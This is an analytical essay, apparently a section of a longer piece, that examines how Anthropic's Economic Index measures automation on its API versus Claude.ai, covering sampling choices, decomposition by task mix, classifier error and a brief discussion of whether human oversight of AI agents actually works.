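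In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He argues that the policies create a false sense of security, because an agency can adopt a faulty algorithm and point to the employee who has the final say. Vendors and agencies may also escape responsibility when something goes wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over.

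Green proposes making institutions justify their systems before using them. An agency would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. Under this approach, "an employee can stop the agent at any time" and "an employee approves every action" would both be claims to test.

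Being able to intervene is closer to real oversight than clicking "approve", but it is harder to observe, and a company can claim it without showing that anyone has ever caught an error. This is the main weakness in Anthropic's position. Anthropic also sells agents, so it benefits from rules that require fewer pauses for approval. Its argument would be stronger if it published how often experienced users who auto-approve actions catch planted errors, compared with users who approve each action themselves.

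Green wrote about government decisions such as those on bail and benefits, where a mistake can seriously harm someone who had no say in the use of the algorithm. Requiring experiments and public review for every agent that renames files would be excessive, and most of the tool calls Anthropic studied were low-risk. Approving individual actions is still valuable where a mistake is irreversible, since it is too late to stop an agent once it has sent the money. A regulator could require both approval and testing only in such cases. For example, a bank that uses an agent to make large transfers could be required to have a person approve each one, and to plant fraudulent transfers to show how many its staff actually stop.

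## How much of the enterprise-consumer gap depends on the measure

A regulator deciding where to require this kind of testing might start with businesses, because Anthropic's figures suggest that they automate far more of their AI use than consumers do. For August 2025, Appel and colleagues classified 77% of API records as automated, compared with 49% of Claude.ai conversations. Anthropic calls its API sample enterprise data and its Claude.ai sample consumer data, so the difference of 28 percentage points looks like a gap between companies and individuals.

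Some of the gap is probably real, but its size depends on who is in the samples, how researchers group the labels and how often the classifier is wrong. The gap reverses when researchers measure autonomy instead of automation.

### The gap in three editions

| Data from | API automation | Claude.ai automation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 77% | 49% | 28 points |
| November 2025 | About 75% | 45% | About 30 points |
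| February 2026 | "Decreased sharply" | Little changed | Narrower |

Anthropic gives no number for February in its main text and shows the size of the API's fall only in an appendix chart. Augmentation on Claude.ai rose only slightly over the same three months, so the gap almost certainly narrowed.

The sharp fall in automation on the API is puzzling, because Anthropic also says that augmentation there increased only slightly. Every record is automated, augmented or unclassified, so the unclassified share must have grown. For example, if automation fell from 77% to 62% and augmentation rose from 12% to 15%, the unclassified share would have risen from 11% to 23%. Among records that fit one of the five modes, automation would then have fallen by only six points, from 87% to 81%.

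Claude Code may help explain the fall in API automation. By February it made up a large share of the sampled API traffic, and it splits coding work into small calls. A call in which the model only reads one more file may not fit any mode, so the automation share could have fallen partly because the records became harder to classify, even if businesses divided work with the model as before. The growth of Claude Code also brought in more people who correct an agent as it works, so some of the fall could reflect more human oversight.

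Anthropic began releasing monthly API data with its June 2026 edition, but the report itself doesn't include an automation share for the API. So August and November 2025 are the best months for examining the gap.

### Who is in each sample

The labels "enterprise" and "consumer" fit the samples only roughly. In November 2025, Anthropic classified 74% of API records as work. On Claude.ai, 46% of conversations were for work, 19% for coursework and 35% for personal use. For example, an API record might come from someone planning meals in a small developer's app, and a Claude.ai conversation might come from an accountant preparing a client's report on a personal subscription.

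Some important business use is in neither sample. The Claude.ai sample covers the Free, Pro and Max plans but not the Team and Enterprise plans that companies buy for their staff. The API sample leaves out companies that reach Claude through a cloud provider such as Amazon, because it covers only traffic that goes directly through Anthropic. Employees who chat with Claude on a company plan probably use it more like other chat users than like an insurer running an overnight program. If so, adding them to the enterprise sample would narrow the gap.

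The August API sample was narrower still, because Appel and colleagues drew it from customers who accounted for about half of Anthropic's direct API usage. If the other customers automated 60% of their use, the automated share for the whole API would be about 69% and the gap about 20 points. If they automated 90%, the gap would be almost 35 points.

It would be more useful to compare work on the API with work on Claude.ai, but the public data for November don't allow this. According to Anthropic's *Data Documentation* (2026), the files break down each task by collaboration mode and, separately, by purpose, but they don't break down purpose by collaboration mode. A researcher can find out how much debugging is automated and how much is for work, but not how much of the debugging for work is automated. Anthropic has both labels for each record, so it could add the missing breakdown without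 reclassifying anything.

Purpose alone probably explains only a small part of the gap. Work's share of use was 28 percentage points higher on the API than on Claude.ai. If work was 20 points more automated than other use on both products, the API's larger share of work would account for 5.6 points of the gap (0.28 × 20).

### Regrouping the same labels

Dropping the records that fit none of the five modes (about 11% on the API and 3.9% on Claude.ai in August) raises the automation share from 77% to 86.5% on the API and from 49% to 51% on Claude.ai. The gap widens from 28 points to a little over 35.

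This calculation assumes that unclassified records split between automation and augmentation in the same proportions as the rest, which may not be true. If all the unclassified API records were automation and none of the unclassified Claude.ai conversations were, the gap would be 39 points. With the opposite assumption, it would be 24.

Researchers could also exclude feedback loops from automation, since the user keeps returning with new information. In November, 64% of API records and 32% of Claude.ai conversations were directive. Counting only these as automation gives a gap of 32 points, close to the original 30, because feedback loops were about equally common on the two products (roughly 11% on the API and 13% on Claude.ai). The ratio of the API share to the Claude.ai share changes more, from 1.7 to 2.

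However, a feedback loop may mean something different on each product. On Claude.ai, a person runs the model's code and pastes in the error message, while on the API, an agent's software can run the code and return the error automatically. Both fit the definition, so similar percentages could hide a large difference in human involvement.

The choice of classifier may matter too. Appel and colleagues found that using an older model lowered the August automation share for Claude.ai from 49% to 45%, but they don't report a similar rerun for the API. The gap would stay at 28 points if the older model also lowered API automation by four points, and would grow to 32 if it had no effect there.

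### Adjusting for the mix of work

API customers might automate more because they bring more tasks that suit automation. In 1955, the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to test this kind of explanation. Demographers use it to find out, for example, whether one town has a higher death rate because its residents are older or because more people die at each age.

The Kitagawa decomposition splits the gap between two products into two parts:

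mix component = sum over tasks of (API share of use − Claude.ai share of use) × average automation share

rate component = sum over tasks of (API automation share − Claude.ai automation share) × average share of use

The averages are across the two products, and the components add up exactly to the gap. The mix component comes from people bringing different tasks to each product. The rate component comes from people automating the same tasks more on one product than on the other.

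Anthropic's public data include the task-level values this calculation needs, but the table uses broader groups to illustrate it. The shares of use are Anthropic's figures for November 2025, while the automation shares are hypothetical values that match the overall totals of 45% and 75%.

| Type of work | Share of Claude.ai use | Share of API use | Claude.ai automation (hypothetical) | API automation (hypothetical) | Mix component | Rate component |
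|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 36% | 52% | 50% | 80% | +10.4 | +13.2 |
| Office and administration | 8% | 15% | 60% | 85% | +5.1 | +2.9 |
| Education | 16% | 4% | 30% | 55% | −5.1 | +2.5 |
| Arts, design and media | 11% | 6% | 45% | 70% | −2.9 | +2.1 |
| Everything else | 29% | 23% | 43% | 62% | −3.1 | +4.9 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 45% | 75% | +4.4 | +25.6 |

With these values, the mix of work explains 4.4 of the 30 points. The true number is probably different, but the shares of use limit how large it can be. For Claude.ai to match the API's mix, 23% of its use would have to move from the other groups into computing and office work. If computing and office work were 30 points more automated than the work they replaced, the mix would explain about seven points. It could explain 23 points only if people automated all computing and office work and none of the other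 work.

In August the two products had more similar mixes of work. If everything outside the eight largest occupational groups is counted as one more group, only about 12% of Claude.ai use would have to move between groups to match the other product's mix. At this level of detail, the mix of work could explain at most 12 points of the 28-point gap.

A breakdown by individual task would probably attribute more of the gap to the mix, because broad groups contain very different kinds of work. Even individual tasks are broad. The most common task on both products, modifying software to correct errors, accounted for 6% of Claude.ai conversations and 10% of API records. It would include both a student asking about one function and a company whose agent repairs a payment system. Claude estimated that a person without AI would need 3.1 hours for the average Claude.ai task and 1.7 hours for the average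 API task. When work differs within a task label, the decomposition wrongly assigns the effect to the rate component.

Task difficulty doesn't seem to be the cause, at least when measured by the years of education needed to understand a task's prompts. Anthropic found almost no relationship between that measure and the task's automation share on either product.

Researchers who use the full data will have to handle missing values. According to Anthropic, "not_classified" covers both records that the privacy filter removed and records that Claude couldn't classify, while "none" means that the record had no collaboration mode. The automation share for a rare task could therefore be as low as the share of records visibly marked as automated, or as high as that share plus everything marked "not_classified". This uncertainty should have little effect on the overall shares, because the least-used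 80% of tasks accounted for only 10.5% of API use and 12.7% of Claude.ai use in August. If the automation share of every rare API task were 20 points too high, the overall API share would be only about two points too high.

### Counting tasks instead of records

Appel and colleagues adjusted for the mix of tasks when they compared countries. They calculated each country's expected automation share by multiplying each task's share of the country's use by that task's worldwide automation share and adding up the results. They then studied the variation that this didn't explain. For the API and Claude.ai, they compared tasks one by one and found that automation was more common than augmentation in 97% of tasks on the API, but in only 47% on Claude.ai.

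This is good evidence that the mix of work doesn't explain the whole gap, because each task counts once no matter how often people use AI for it. If people automated each task equally on both products, the two percentages would be similar, apart from tasks that appear on only one product.

The 50-point difference still exaggerates the gap because the count treats a task that is barely more automated than augmented the same as one that is almost entirely automated. Overall, automation led augmentation by 65 points on the API (77 − 12) and by two points on Claude.ai (49 − 47). If the lead varied across tasks in a bell curve around these averages, with a standard deviation of 32 points, automation would be ahead in 98% of API tasks and 52% of Claude.ai tasks. Those numbers are close to the published ones, so the count by task may add little to the averages.

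Suppressed data affect this count more than they affect the overall shares, because Appel and colleagues entered suppressed modes as zero. Their data cover roughly 2,050 API tasks, and the least-used 80% averaged about 64 records each. With 12% augmentation, a task of that size would have seven or eight augmented records spread over three modes, so each mode would fall below the minimum of 15.

The zeros probably distort the Claude.ai figure more, because they can tip a nearly balanced task towards automation. Such tasks should be common on Claude.ai and rare on the API, where automation usually leads by a wide margin. Without the zeros, the Claude.ai figure might be below 47%, and the gap wider.

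### What classifier errors could do

If the classifier has the same error rates on both products, the published gap is too small. A sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85 would make a true gap of 40 points look like 30, by the Rogan-Gladen formula.

If labeling errors differ between the two products, their measured automation rates can differ even when the true rates are equal. In the next table, people automate exactly 60% of their use on both products. Sensitivity and specificity refer to the "automated" label.

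| For every 1,000 records | API | Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Truly automated | 600 | 600 |
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Specificity | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Automated and labelled automated | 570 | 480 |
| Not automated but labelled automated | 200 | 20 |
| Measured automation share | 77% | 50% |

The measured shares almost match the published figures for August, even though the true gap is zero. The error rates are illustrative because Anthropic hasn't published sensitivity or specificity for either product.

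Specificity could be low on the API because an isolated prompt-response pair from the middle of a collaboration can look like a complete task. On Claude.ai, a classifier might more often make the opposite error and label delegation as collaboration. For example, if someone hands over one translation and then another, the classifier could mistake the separate requests for iteration.

Classification errors would have to be very common to explain the whole gap. Suppose all the Claude.ai labels were correct, the classifier recognised every automated API record, and the true automated share on the API was also 49%. The classifier would then have to mislabel 55% of the remaining API records as automated to produce the published 77%. If errors explained only half the gap, the true API share would be 63%, and the classifier would have to mislabel 38% of the remaining records.

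Anthropic could test how much the missing context matters by classifying chats the way it classifies API traffic. It could take one random prompt-response pair from each of 100,000 Claude.ai conversations, classify the pair on its own, and compare the result with the label for the whole conversation. If 60% of the pairs counted as automated, compared with 49% of the conversations, the missing context would have added 11 points to the automated share. The effect on API traffic might be smaller, because many API requests are single exchanges with no missing context. Outside researchers could run the same test on WildChat.

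### Autonomy and human involvement

The gap reverses if we measure autonomy instead of automation. In November 2025, Anthropic found that Claude.ai users left more decisions to the model on average than API users did. API users gave Claude less autonomy at every level of task complexity, so harder tasks on Claude.ai don't explain the difference. Businesses may therefore hand over complete tasks more often than consumers do, while letting the model decide less about how to do them.

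The reversal might also depend on missing context. An agent that repairs a program makes many decisions during a session, but in a single prompt-response pair it may only choose which file to open. Splitting the session into pairs could therefore both raise the API's automation share and lower its autonomy score.

Human involvement is lower on the API than in chat, but still common. A person presumably started almost every Claude.ai conversation, while Anthropic estimated in its study of agents that 73% of API tool calls had a human in the loop. The difference of about 27 points is close to the automation gap, but the two gaps measure different properties and use different units of analysis.

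Anthropic's March 2026 report moves in a single sentence from the high share of directive use on the API to the idea that these workflows depend less on people. The directive label is useful for comparing how people hand over tasks, but it provides little evidence about whether a person needs to supervise the result.

### Evidence for a real difference between products

Some API tasks are hard to explain except as automation. In November 2025, Anthropic found that writing personalised sales emails made up 0.47% of API records and sorting emails into fixed categories made up 0.23%. People are unlikely to request each email's category by hand. Office and administrative tasks grew by three percentage points between August and November, to 13% of API traffic. By February, automated trading and sales outreach had at least doubled their shares.

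Anthropic's June 2026 edition has the strongest comparison of products. It used the same 1-to-5 autonomy scale for Claude Code and for a combined group of chat and Cowork conversations. Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average and higher for 26 of the 31 output types shown. For scripts and code snippets, the difference was 0.53 points.

Using a method similar to a Kitagawa decomposition, Anthropic found that about two thirds of the gap, or 0.25 points, came from users leaving more to Claude for the same type of output. The rest came from differences in what people produced. Blog posts are a clear example of the larger effect, with a median of one human prompt in Claude Code compared with 13 rounds in chat or Cowork.

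The model people used doesn't explain the whole gap. Models in the more capable Opus class served 54% of Claude Code sessions, but only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. When Anthropic compared only conversations with Sonnet models, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. Combining Cowork with chat may make the gap look smaller, because Cowork also lets people hand work to agents.

This comparison avoids the main weakness of the API data because Claude could read whole sessions for both Claude Code and chat. It also gives reason to be cautious about the low autonomy scores on the API, since Claude Code accounts for much of the sampled API traffic yet scores higher than chat here. Missing context may not be the only reason for the difference, because the API scores come from an earlier period and include many other programs.

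People also choose which product to use. Someone who wants to approve every sentence of an article will probably write it in chat, while someone who only wants a finished draft may prefer Claude Code. Anthropic could reduce the effect of this choice by comparing sessions from the same person, which the data linked to its Economic Index Survey should allow. If the same people left more decisions to Claude in Claude Code than in chat when producing the same type of output, the product would be a more likely cause of the difference.

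Claude Code use also differs from enterprise use. At weekends, its users work more on games, trading programs and designing AI agents, and many of them may be hobbyists. The comparison is evidence of a difference between products, but it doesn't show that businesses delegate more than consumers.

### Why the gap matters for estimates of job exposure

Anthropic also uses API traffic to estimate which jobs AI is most likely to change. Its measure, observed exposure, counts tasks that a language model could in theory speed up and that people already do with Claude at work. It gives augmented use half the weight of fully automated use, and it treats API use itself as a sign of automation. For example, customer service tasks are common on the API, and Anthropic says they raised the exposure of customer service representatives.

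Counting a task as fully automated rather than augmented can double its contribution to the exposure measure. For example, suppose a company's support staff use an API-based app to draft replies, and they edit each draft before sending it. If this work takes 60% of their time, it adds 60 percentage points to their exposure when counted as fully automated, but 30 when counted as augmented.

The effect could be large for programmers. Anthropic says coding is moving from Claude.ai to the API and suggests that this may signal more imminent change in the jobs involved. Some of that movement comes from the growth of Claude Code. When a programmer switches from pasting code into Claude.ai to working in Claude Code, their usage moves from the consumer data to the enterprise data. This could raise exposure for programmers even if they still review every change.

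Counting API use as a sign of automation is reasonable for predicting how work will change. Building a model into a company's software takes money and planning, so companies that do it may be more likely to reorganise jobs, even if they keep people involved. But the assumption is a poor one for studying oversight. Anthropic could show whether the ranking of occupations depends on it by publishing exposure with and without the assumption.

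### How each choice changes the gap

The starting point is the 28-point gap in August 2025 unless the table gives another month. The effects overlap, so adding them would be misleading.

| Choice | Effect on the gap | How well we know the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Use November 2025 instead of August | Widens to about 30 points | Fairly well, although Anthropic also changed classifiers |
| Use February 2026 | Narrows | Direction only from the main text, and part of the change may come from unclassified records |
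| Include all direct API customers | About 20 points if the missing half automated 60%, almost 35 if it automated 90% | Poorly, because both values are hypothetical |
| Compare only work use | Unknown | Poorly, because the November data lack the necessary breakdown |
| Drop unclassified records | Widens to about 35 points | Well, as arithmetic, but unclassified records may differ from the rest |
| Count only directive use in November | Changes from about 30 to 32 points | Well |
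| Adjust for the mix of work | Probably narrows by several points, and by at most 12 using broad groups | Moderately, until someone publishes the calculation by task |
| Count tasks instead of records | Widens to 50 points | Well for the published count, but hidden modes distort it |
| Correct equal classifier errors | Widens | Direction well, size unknown |
| Correct unequal classifier errors | Could narrow, remove or widen it | Poorly, because nobody has published error rates by product |
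| Measure autonomy in November | Reverses, with Claude.ai higher | Direction fairly well, but isolated pairs may lower the API score |
| Measure human involvement | The API is lower, though most tool calls appear to involve a person | Moderately, because Anthropic has no matching chat figure |
| Compare complete Claude Code sessions with chat and Cowork | Claude Code scores 0.37 points higher on autonomy | Fairly well for these products, but not for businesses and consumers |
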